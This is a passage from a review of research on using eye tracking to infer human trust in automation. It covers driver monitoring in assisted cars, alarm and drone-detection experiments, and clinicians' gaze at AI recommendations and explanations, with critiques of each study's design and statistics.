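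Drivers in two of the groups were more likely to handle a phone or other object, or to take both hands off the wheel, in their second fortnight of using the system than in their first. This is what we would expect if their trust was growing. The third group did these things often from the start. According to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by IIHS, the American road-safety institute that helped to run the trial, this group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system.

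The third group may have trusted the car more. Its members had the newest software, which kept the steering assistance on more continuously than the original version did, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. But the researchers surveyed attitudes to technology only at the start and end, so they had no trust ratings to compare with changes in behaviour during the month. They also had no eye tracker. Analysts coded drivers' activities from video and discarded footage in poor light, so the results provide little evidence about driving at night.

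### When the car tells drivers where to look

The Volvo checked whether drivers were holding the wheel, but newer cars monitor drivers' eyes, which makes it harder to infer trust from gaze. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval requirements for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. Above ten kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car must step up the warning within another three seconds, tell them to take control within five more, and begin a safe stop after at most 18 seconds in all.

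Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also covers repeated shorter glances away. As Nkusi and colleagues applied its protocol, a car warns drivers once they have looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period.

Suppose Ines and Paul are travelling in a Level 2 car that enforces only the five-second limit. Ines would like to look up once a minute, as she did in the self-driving car. To avoid warnings, she repeatedly looks away for five seconds and then glances at the road for a fifth of a second, the shortest look the regulation accepts. She now makes between 11 and 12 checking glances a minute, almost as many as Paul's 12, although she trusts the car as much as before. Her monitoring ratio of about 4 per cent would still distinguish her from Paul. The ten-second limit would hide that difference too, because it requires both of them to watch the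 road at least two-thirds of the time. The UN regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, so Ines may not be able to avoid warnings this way for long.

In a car that monitors the driver's eyes, looking at the road prevents warnings as well as crashes, so even a driver who expects no failures has a reason to do it. The regulation does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as relevant to driving, so a wary driver's repeated glances to check whether the automation is on count toward the five-second limit just as glances at a message do.

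UNECE acknowledges that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, and that current monitoring can detect only physical signs of disengagement, not whether a driver's mind is wandering. The five-second limit is also generous. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a comment by a European road-safety group, cites a 2006 study in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

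Drivers soon learn which responses will stop a system's warnings. In another trial that IIHS describes, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel within about three seconds. Over the month, they responded faster and triggered fewer of the more urgent warnings, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. A researcher who judged vigilance by response time would have wrongly concluded that they were becoming more careful.

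### Five drives under a gaze limit

Nkusi and colleagues studied trust and gaze in a simulated car that enforced both the five-second and the ten-second limit. In two successive experiments, 45 people each made five 25-minute drives through a city, a day or two apart. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz, and a holder for their own phone. Before each drive, the experimenter reminded them that they had to monitor the car, but also asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make themselves comfortable.

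In the first experiment, with 22 people, the car handled everything until the last drive. In the second, with 23 people, it reached an announced limit five times per drive, for example at a difficult left turn or in heavy rain. It then sounded a signal, issued a request for the driver to take over, and switched itself off four seconds later.

In both experiments, the car failed without warning near the end of the last drive. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier in its lane, while the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

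| | No limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust over the five drives | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Time looking off the road | about 20% | about 20% |
| Drivers who acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, collided | 2 | 1 |

The group that encountered the automation's limits trusted the car less and looked at the instrument cluster more, but its total time looking away from the road did not differ detectably. Looking at the cluster counts as looking away from the road, so these drivers probably spent less time looking at other things, such as the tablet. Reading the takeover messages can explain only part of the large difference in looks at the cluster, because five four-second requests and five three-second confirmations that the automation was back on take up about 2 per cent of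 a 25-minute drive.

Nkusi and colleagues also conclude that the limits lowered trust, but this is less clear. People in the second group already trusted the car significantly less before their first drive, when they had not met any limits, and the gap did not change detectably from drive to drive. The researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, 64 per cent of the first group had taken part in simulator studies before, compared with 35 per cent of the second. The second group may have been warier from the start, regardless of the limits.

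Changes over time are easier to interpret because they compare the same people. Averaged over both groups, trust before a drive was higher by the third drive than at the first, and it stayed higher. The share of gaze on the cluster was lower in the fourth and fifth drives than in the first. Trust and monitoring moved in opposite directions, as expected, although drivers could also have looked at the display less because they had practice reading it. Trust fell slightly in the days between drives, and it also fell after the failure.

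Without limits, the apparent shift towards longer single glances reversed in the fifth drive, which looked similar to the second. The researchers suggest that drivers expected something unusual in their last session. With limits, the shift was slight. The researchers did not test either pattern statistically.

The total time drivers spent looking away from the road did not change significantly over the five drives, and the researchers suspect that the warnings kept it steady. The average of 20 per cent was well below the one-third that the ten-second limit allows, but drivers may have stayed below the limit to be safe, and the limit could still have restrained those who wanted to look away most. A simulator study could test this by switching the warnings off for a random half of the drivers and recording when they would have sounded. If time spent looking away then rose with trust in that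 half only, the warnings had been hiding the relation.

When the car failed, drivers who had met limits reacted sooner (p = 0.04). In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had met limits would react sooner about two times in three. Lower trust may have helped these drivers, but so may practice, because they had already taken over at least 20 times. The difference in near-collisions, eight drivers against four, could easily be chance in groups this small. Nkusi and colleagues did not relate the responses to where each driver was looking when the car passed the sign, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slow drivers had failed to look or had looked and waited for the car to brake.

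They recommend that future cars track how many of a driver's glances exceed a shorter threshold, such as one second, and adapt their warnings to the driver's behaviour and trust. But if a car estimated trust from gaze, its warnings would change the behaviour it was measuring. Once it tightened the limit for a driver who seemed too trusting, that driver would look up more, and the car would register a fall in trust that might not have happened.

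### Changing rules and eyes-off driving

The rules on assisted driving are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports in *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* that the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a new series of amendments to Regulation No. 171 for a vote in June 2026. Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring assistance too close to full automation. The site's *UN R171* (2026) describes a further proposal, which the working party sent for a vote in November. Under it, cars would no longer have to prompt drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A car that doesn't check the driver's hands has to depend more on tracking their eyes. At 130 kilometres an hour, it travels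 180 metres in the five seconds before a warning.

Manual driving will also stop being a neutral comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* records the adoption of a separate UN regulation for systems that warn drivers who look away for too long, whether or not the car is assisting. In cars with such a system, a study comparing manual with assisted driving will also compare two sets of warnings. Researchers should therefore report how long drivers can look away in each mode before a warning, record every warning, and exclude the gaze data immediately after each one, as they would after a question about trust.

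The wording of UN text No. 185, which covers automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), was finalized in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Drivers of cars with these systems could watch a film, so researchers could repeat on real roads the kind of study that has worked best in simulators. They still could not stage a failure, so they would have to compare gaze with spoken trust ratings and wait for the car to make mistakes.

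## Trust in alarms and automated detection on screens

Researchers also study trust at a desk, where an operator watches gauges, maps or video feeds while software flags faults or targets. These studies avoid much of the uncertainty of studies in cars, and researchers can stage as many failures as they like. A gauge stays in one place on the screen, so it is easy to tell when someone looks at it. The researcher also decides how often the software errs, which nobody knows exactly for a car on a public road. Because every event has a correct answer, the researcher can check whether people who looked less missed more. Kohn and colleagues suggest eye tracking for tasks like these, in which the automation or its work occupies a distinct area.

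Alarms also make gaze harder to interpret because they are meant to attract attention. Operators will look at a flashing alarm whether or not they trust it, so their next look is more informative. A trusting operator may respond straight away, while a doubtful one looks at the gauge or the video first.

### What "90 per cent reliable" leaves out

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss), and a single reliability figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024), an experiment on judging alarms on a simulated surveillance map, defines reliability as the share of all events that the system classifies correctly. Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, instead use the share of targets that the aid finds, which doesn't account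 for false alarms. Both experiments included a 90 per cent reliability level, but the figure measures something different in each.

Suppose an alarm checks 1,000 readings, of which 50 are faults, and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the faults and 90 per cent of the normal readings.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 45 | 5 |
| No fault | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are genuine, but when the alarm is silent, it is wrong only 5 times in 860. An operator who checks the gauge after every alarm and hardly ever at other times is therefore sensible. If a researcher counts all looks at the gauge together, this operator will seem to distrust the system, although they trust its silence almost completely. Researchers should analyse the two periods separately, because looks after an alarm show how far people trust its warnings, while looks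 in quiet periods show how far they trust its silence.

### Drones with good and bad sensors

In a 2019 experiment by Lu and Sarter, participants searched six drone video feeds for certain targets with the help of detection software that was either 95 or 50 per cent reliable. Only some participants received information about its reliability. Participants looked at the less reliable software more often and for longer. The information could also affect their trust and how they searched, including the average distance their eyes jumped between fixations. Lu and Sarter concluded that eye tracking is a very promising way to infer trust.

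Where the software shows its results affects how an operator's gaze can be interpreted. Rogers and Khasawneh point out that in the drone task Lu and Sarter described in 2018, the automation was in the same area of interest as the video. An operator who looks at that area for 30 seconds may be reading what the software has flagged, which suggests trust, or searching the video for what it has missed, which suggests distrust.

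Rogers and Khasawneh therefore put the automation in a separate part of the screen. Thirty students searched for red dots along the drones' flight paths during a 20-minute mission. They could steer the camera view with a joystick or wait for the automation's cues. The automation found 90 per cent of targets for half of the students and 50 per cent for the other half. The students rated their trust every two minutes.

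When supervising four drones, students with the less reliable aid trusted it less on average and looked at the video for longer. The correlations between trust ratings and reliance were moderate. If Rogers and Khasawneh calculated them across both groups, part of the relation comes from the difference between the two aids, which would affect gaze and ratings even if neither influenced the other. Correlations within each group would be a stronger test, but with only 15 people per group they would be imprecise.

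The students with the good aid were also told that their drones had new sensors, while those with the poor aid were told that theirs were old or worn out. The experiment therefore can't separate what the students learned by watching the aid from what they believed because of the instructions.

### Three displays and one level of trust

In a 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people supervised three automated displays side by side, which were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. They spread their attention about equally across the displays from start to finish. If they had looked at each display in proportion to how often it failed, the split would have been 60, 30 and 10 per cent. They also noticed roughly the same share of failures at every level of reliability.

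Foroughi and colleagues take this as evidence of system-wide trust, in which someone who monitors several automated displays will by default form one level of trust for the whole system instead of one for each display. The pasteurisation experiments only partly fit this account, because distrust spread within a pump but not to separate equipment.

Participants may also have failed to learn which display was worse. After 20 events on each, the 85 per cent display will have failed three times on average and the 95 per cent display once, but there is about a one in five chance that the 85 per cent display has failed no more often than the other. This estimate assumes that people notice every failure, but participants overlooked some. They overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, probably because a false alarm draws the eyes to the error and a miss gives no sign. A display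 whose errors are mostly misses can therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Looking at displays equally does not prove that a person trusts them equally. Someone who checks three displays in a fixed order will divide their gaze equally even if they know that one of them is poor. A fixed order takes little thought, which helps when there is a lot to do.

Rogers and Khasawneh's poor aid missed five times as many targets as the good one, and Foroughi's worst display failed six times as often as the best. Such similar gaps in reliability don't explain why gaze followed reliability in the drone experiment but not here. A more likely reason is that each student used only one aid and had heard whether its sensors were good. Similarly, in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment with engine gauges, the group that looked least had automation whose reliability was constant and high.

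A researcher could test these explanations by telling half the participants which display is worst and asking everyone to rate each display separately. If the informed half looked at the worst display more, the others probably hadn't known which one it was. If the informed half rated it lower but still looked at all three equally, routine would explain where they looked. Equal ratings from people who knew the failure rates would be the best evidence for system-wide trust.

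PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that a pilot's trust in one part of a system can affect their trust in all of it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. But experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so people may start with system-wide trust and learn to judge each part separately.

### Automation that almost never fails

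In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) studied performance, trust and visual attention when automation rarely errs. This case matters most for safety, since few organisations would install an alarm that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but it is also the hardest to study.

If software is 99.5 per cent reliable and handles 200 events in a session, it will fail once on average. If the failures are random, 37 per cent of participants will see none. Researchers therefore have to schedule the failures, and each participant gets only one or two chances to notice one. A detection score based on a single failure is either 0 or 100 per cent, so researchers can learn little from it about one person and have to compare the group that noticed the failure with the group that didn't.

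A participant who notices the failure learns that the system is fallible and may trust it less. One who overlooks it has seen no errors and may trust the system more. Trust ratings at the end of the session will then differ partly because the participants looked in different places, so researchers can't treat those ratings as the cause of where participants looked. A rating taken before the failure avoids this problem.

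### Trust that rises while the aid stays the same

In a 2025 experiment by Sato and colleagues, 75 people took part in three sessions in which they did a tracking task and monitored a system with a signalling aid that was 70 per cent reliable. The aid's reliability never changed, so it can't explain any change in gaze. The researchers presented the aid to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy, meaning a system that performs its functions without human input.

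People's ratings of their trust in what the aid does rose over the sessions, while their ratings of trust based on how it works and why its designers built it did not. People also looked at the monitoring task less, as expected when trust rises. Both changes occurred whichever label the aid had, which suggests that the word "autonomy" alone doesn't change how people watch a system, though an aid that actually acted on its own might.

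Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated use can help people match their trust to what a system can do. For that to be true here, participants must have trusted the aid too little at first, and a rise in trust doesn't show that they did. They may have trusted it more because they looked less and so saw fewer of its errors. A better test would give one group a 95 per cent reliable aid and another a 50 per cent reliable one. If people learn what an aid can do, the difference in trust between the two groups should grow with use. If trust rose equally in both, familiarity would be the better explanation.

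### Watching a task the software has taken over

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army laboratory report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used gaze directly as a measure of trust. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once in a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery: warning lights, tracking, radio messages and fuel tanks. When estimated workload was high, software could take over a task. The software scored about 80 per cent on each task (85 for tracking).

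Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks. Handoffs were voluntary in two blocks, where the software suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. They were forced in the other two, where the software took tasks and gave them back without the aviator's approval. One block of each kind also had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act.

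Vogl and colleagues measured dwell time, the share of looking time that aviators spent on a task while the software was doing it, and took more looking as a sign of less trust. After each block, the aviators rated from 1 to 7 how well the system performed and how well they understood it. The table averages results across the blocks with and without the panel, and its p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

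| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time on fuel tanks | 25.6% | 13.0% | 0.049 |
| Dwell time on radio | 17.1% | 11.9% | 0.10 |
| Dwell time on warning lights | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.15 |
| Dwell time on tracking | 11.6% | 10.1% | 0.64 |
| Trust rating, performance | 3.95 | 4.19 | 0.40 |
| Trust rating, understanding | 5.06 | 5.08 | 0.89 |

Aviators looked at the automated fuel task about twice as much when handoffs were forced as when they were voluntary, although the software was equally reliable in both cases and trust ratings hardly differed. Vogl and colleagues assume that less looking means more trust, and so conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust and that dwell time is more sensitive to trust than ratings are. However, comparing dwell time with ratings is supposed to test that assumption.

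The aviators had another reason to look at the fuel task in the forced blocks, because the software could return it at any moment while the tanks kept draining. An aviator who failed to notice would lose points, so it made sense to watch the task however well the software was managing it. In the voluntary blocks, the aviators decided who had the task, so they already knew. Researchers could separate the two explanations by playing a tone whenever the software hands a task back. If the difference in dwell time then disappeared, distrust would not be the cause.

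Dwell time during automated periods may also depend on how long the software managed the task. Suppose a pilot looks at the fuel tanks equally often whether or not the software is managing them. If the software manages them for 10 per cent of one block and 20 per cent of another, twice as many of the pilot's looks at the tanks will fall in automated periods in the second block. Researchers should therefore divide the dwell time for each task by the time for which that task was automated.

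A statistical model that combined the trust measures correctly identified whether a block had forced or voluntary handoffs 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that aviators behaved differently in the two kinds of block, but not how well the model could distinguish a trusting aviator from a distrustful one. Vogl and colleagues suggest that future systems could monitor dwell time to detect declining trust, but such a system might wrongly classify a sensible check as distrust.

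### Estimating an operator's trust during the task

Lu and Sarter hoped to infer trust in real time, so that a system could respond as soon as an operator trusted it too much or too little. According to *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Lu's later work compared five ways of modelling eye-tracking data, from logistic regression to neural networks, and examined their accuracy for individuals and for groups. A model built for one operator can allow for that person's habits, such as unusually long fixations, but it needs many trust ratings from them first. A group model could be used on a new operator at once, but it has to account for differences between people that are unrelated to trust.

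*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* then built a model of whether an operator's trust was too high, too low or about right. Ten people judged 30 events at each of four levels of software reliability (50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent), and the researchers told them the level beforehand. When the software detected something suspicious, an alert appeared in the bottom right corner of the screen, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The most useful gaze measures included the durations of fixations and of the jumps between them.

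The participants rated their trust after every six events, which gives 200 ratings for 1,200 events. A second model, based on assumptions about how trust changes over time, estimated the values between ratings. If the gaze model was trained on one trust value per event, five in six of those values were estimates. It could then perform well by reproducing the second model's assumptions without measuring what people felt.

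The alerts may also have affected the gaze measures directly. Each alert drew the eyes from the map to the corner, and long jumps take more time than short ones. Software that raises more false alarms produces more alerts, so a change in reliability could alter the jumps even if trust stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues describe results on the pattern of eye movements as inconsistent, and this may be one reason. Deciding whether trust is too high also requires measuring trust and reliability on the same scale, but a questionnaire score of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean that someone expects the system to be right 70 per cent of the time.

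Adding other signals to eye tracking can help predict trust. In another experiment, researchers recorded operators' heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and button clicks during a remote monitoring task. Their model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in trust ratings on trials not used to train it. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much gaze contributed. Predicting ratings on new trials is also easier than predicting them for new people if the model was trained on other trials from the same operators.

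*RelEYEance* uses gaze to estimate whether people rely too much, too little or appropriately on alarms suggested by AI. Reliance is easier to verify than trust, but outcomes alone can mislead, since an operator who accepts a correct alarm without checking it gets the right answer by luck. The model therefore uses gaze patterns that show whether the operator verified the alarm. In a second study, it reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were working. An operator may skip the check because they trust the alarm or because they are in a hurry, but a reminder would be useful in either case.

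## Trust in AI advice and attention to its explanations

An alarm gives an operator two things to look at, the warning and the data behind it. AI advice often adds an explanation. For example, software might recommend a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs, and display a short explanation beside the image. The doctor can then look at the recommendation, the explanation or the X-ray itself.

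Researchers expect drivers who trust a self-driving car to look at the road less. This expectation doesn't carry over to advice, because a driver can rely on the car without looking at anything, but a doctor has to read a recommendation to follow it. The doctor also has to make the diagnosis, so looking at the X-ray may be ordinary work and not a check on the software. The nearest equivalent to a driver looking up from a movie to check the road is a doctor going back to the X-ray after reading the advice.

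Attention to explanations is the hardest to interpret. A doctor may read an explanation for a long time because she doubts the recommendation, finds the reasoning interesting, can't follow it, or is being persuaded by it. The table lists some common patterns.

| Gaze pattern | What it could mean | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Long look at the recommendation | Copying it, comparing it with one's own answer, or surprise | The person's answer before seeing the advice, and whether it then moves towards the advice |
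| Long look at the explanation | Doubt, interest, confusion, acceptance, or a long text | How long the person needs to read a similar text when nothing depends on it, and whether they can say what it meant |
| Hardly any look at the explanation | Trust, agreement with the advice, or a belief that explanations are useless | Whether the person also skips explanations when the advice contradicts their own answer |
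| Many switches between advice and evidence | Checking, uncertainty, a hard case, or an explanation that directs the eyes to the evidence | Whether the person catches wrong advice, and how they look at the same case without an explanation |
| No return to the evidence | Trust, good knowledge of the evidence already, or immediate rejection of the advice | Looks at the evidence before the advice appeared, and the final decision |

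### Using a suggestion without trusting it

*Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022), an early experiment of this kind, compared gaze with both trust and reliance. The analysis covered 35 people, who worked out what ten structures of coloured blocks would look like from above or below. They coloured in their answers on a grid of 16 squares, and after they had clicked on four squares, an AI suggestion appeared on the other side of the screen. One group always got correct suggestions, another got a small mistake in four of the ten, and a third got serious mistakes every time.

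After each puzzle, participants rated how much they had relied on the suggestion and how much they had trusted it, each from 1 to 7. The gaze measure was the share of fixation time they spent on the suggestion instead of on the picture or their own grid. The table shows how this share correlated with the other measures.

| Share of gaze on the suggestion and ... | View from above (easy) | View from below (hard) |
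|---|---|---|
| agreement between final answer and suggestion | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| self-reported reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| self-reported trust | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Cao and Huang describe gaze as strongly related to agreement and reliance, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. They also tested significance as if the roughly 170 puzzles per view were independent, although the puzzles came from the same 35 people, so the result for agreement is doubtful.

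The finding of no relation between gaze and trust is better supported, because trust varied so much between the groups. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 6.2 in the group with perfect suggestions, 4.3 in the group with occasional small mistakes and 2.3 in the group with serious ones. The share of gaze on the suggestion did not differ detectably between the three groups.

Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest why. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. Others used a poor suggestion as a hint, for example by copying its orientation and choosing the colours themselves. These people relied on a suggestion that they did not fully trust. Conversely, someone who solves the puzzle alone and then sees that the AI gave the same answer may trust it completely without having relied on it. Copying and comparing both take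 time, so people who trust the AI and people who don't can end up with the same share of gaze.

Agreement is a poor measure of reliance in this task too. In a practice round without AI, participants got 99 per cent of the squares right when the view was from above. Someone that skilled will agree with a perfect AI on almost every square without looking at its advice. Agreement is a better measure of reliance when the puzzles are hard, since participants got only 49 per cent right on their own.

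### Doctors and dangerous advice

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describe the same experiment. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The mock ward had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

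Each doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then displayed recommended doses, presented as an AI's, with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations, and the recommended doses were dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors.

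These doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. They fixated on the explanations slightly more when the advice was unsafe (94 fixations against 75), but the difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after seeing unsafe advice.

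Applying the driving rule to that last result would wrongly suggest that the doctors trusted the dangerous advice. The full group of 38 said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92 per cent if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They could probably reject the advice without checking anything again, because the errors were extreme and the doctors had examined the patient and settled on a dose minutes earlier.

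The extra fixations on unsafe advice are also less informative than they seem. Fixation counts grow with time, and one of each doctor's two unsafe cases ended with the nurse trying up to three times to change the doctor's mind. If the count included that conversation, the doctors may have fixated more because they had longer to look at the screen. Reporting the share of time spent on each area would have made this easier to judge. Senior doctors also made up only 32 per cent of the gaze sample, compared with 55 per cent of the whole group, and junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often.

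For each patient, Nagendran and colleagues used the same four explanations whether the AI's advice was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the design simple, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. The experiment therefore can't show whether doctors would study an explanation that revealed a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

One of the four explanations listed past cases from which the AI had supposedly learned. Doctors rated its usefulness at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, well below their rating of 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to its size, they looked at it more than at any of the other three, about six times as much as chance would predict, probably because it contained a lot of text and took longer to read. The number of fixations did not correlate with how useful the doctors found the explanation for any of the four.

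Nagendran and colleagues did not ask about trust, but they did measure how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first prescribes 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres towards the advice, which gives an influence score of 0.25. A score of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and one means the doctor adopted it. The researchers found no strong evidence that influence was related to the number of fixations, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The study therefore did not reproduce Cao and Huang's link between gaze and reliance, but 19 doctors are too few to rule it out.

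### Sending readers back to the X-ray

If an explanation helps people check advice, they should go back to the evidence after reading it. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* with 56 people, from medical students to experienced hospital doctors. Each person judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Every X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong.

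Half of the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and a feature to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card did not include a second verdict or the AI's level of confidence. The table shows the averages for the six wrong recommendations.

| | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Switches of gaze between recommendation and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
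| Switches per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 51% | 57% |

Participants who had the card switched their gaze back and forth about 40 per cent more often than those who did not. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, but they took longer over the whole decision, and the share of that time they spent on the image did not differ. Each group had 28 people, who each saw six wrong recommendations, so the difference in rejections was about nine out of 168. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence that the card improved diagnoses. Despite switching their gaze more often, participants with the card still accepted more than four in ten of the wrong recommendations.

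The experiment also does not show that people with the card trusted the AI less, because Han and colleagues collected no trust ratings. The card named a place to look, so it could have led people to look at the X-ray without changing their trust, much as a briefing about a car's displays can make drivers look at them. Han and colleagues warn that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty, a difficult image or a more demanding screen.

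All participants also switched more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This comparison is weaker because each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, and the six images with wrong advice may have been harder to read. The researchers had only a rough difficulty score to correct for this. The comparison between people with and without the card doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw the same images.

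Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) treated the same eye movements as a drawback in an earlier study of dentists, *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*. They recorded dentists looking for tooth decay on X-rays, sometimes with AI support that the dentists could switch on and off. When support was available, the dentists' gaze moved from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray 912 times and from the X-ray to the list 896 times. The researchers were studying how easy the software was to use, and they warn that such systems should not draw too much attention away from the image.

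Both interpretations are reasonable, and the number of switches doesn't show which is right. Some of the recorded switches may not have been looks at the list. Without AI support, when there was no list on the screen, the researchers still counted 131 moves from that area to the X-ray and 127 back. They had widened every area of interest by three degrees to allow for tracking errors, so looks near the edge of the X-ray could count as looks at the neighbouring area.

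The dentists' use of the switch, which a researcher could track from mouse clicks alone, may be more revealing than their gaze. On average, they first turned the AI on after 44 per cent of their viewing time on an image, and they kept it on for about a quarter of that time. This suggests that they formed their own view before consulting the AI for a second opinion.

### Why surprising advice gets more attention

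In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded how long 283 people spent on AI advice in an online study, without tracking their eyes. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of data, saw the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice.

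Participants took 54 per cent as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues conclude that people pay attention to an explanation when the AI surprises them. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. In all these cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, and the student was the easiest in the set to judge. The test therefore shows that people skim explanations they don't need, but gives little evidence of how they read the others.

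Surprise can increase checking even if a person's trust in the AI stays exactly the same. In this study, people's first choices were right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI's suggestions about 73 per cent. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is wrong when the two agree is

(0.345 × 0.27) / (0.345 × 0.27 + 0.655 × 0.73) = 16%

and when they disagree it is

(0.655 × 0.27) / (0.655 × 0.27 + 0.345 × 0.73) = 41%

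Someone who knows exactly how good the AI is has about two and a half times as much reason to check a suggestion that contradicts them as one that agrees with them. A user who disagrees with the AI more often might therefore pay more attention to its explanations on average, and an analyst could mistake this for distrust. Researchers should record people's own answers and analyse agreement and disagreement separately.

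The format of an explanation also mattered. All three formats in the study gave the same information about how much each fact about the student had counted towards the prediction. The second choice took 1.9 times as long with highlighting in the data table as with a suggestion that had no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with written text. Two systems can therefore get very different amounts of attention because one presents its explanations as written text.

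People took longest with the written text, which was the most persuasive format, especially for those with no experience of AI. When the AI contradicted their first choice and they had a text to read, these inexperienced people switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if it was right and 73 per cent if it was wrong. Attention to the explanation seems to have gone with acceptance here, but with hardly any improvement in telling good advice from bad. Among people who saw the same format, however, taking longer did not significantly predict a change of mind.

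Decision time is ambiguous because a participant who spends 20 seconds on the second choice may be reading the explanation or going back to the student's grades. An eye tracker could tell these apart. But Spillner and colleagues worry that people who know about the tracker would read more carefully than usual, which might remove the skimming researchers want to study.

### Trust and the use of evidence

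*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the study that relates trust most directly to the difference between explanations and evidence, also used no eye tracker. It asked 208 people online to assess an AI that checked factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty. All participants could click to open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

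Participants decided each time whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and ticked the sources they had based that decision on. People who reported more trust in the AI at the end had reported using its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the documents less often (r = −0.29). If gaze follows reported use, people with more trust would look longer at the explanations and less at the documents, and a measure that added the two times together could miss both relations. Both correlations are too weak to identify a trusting person reliably.

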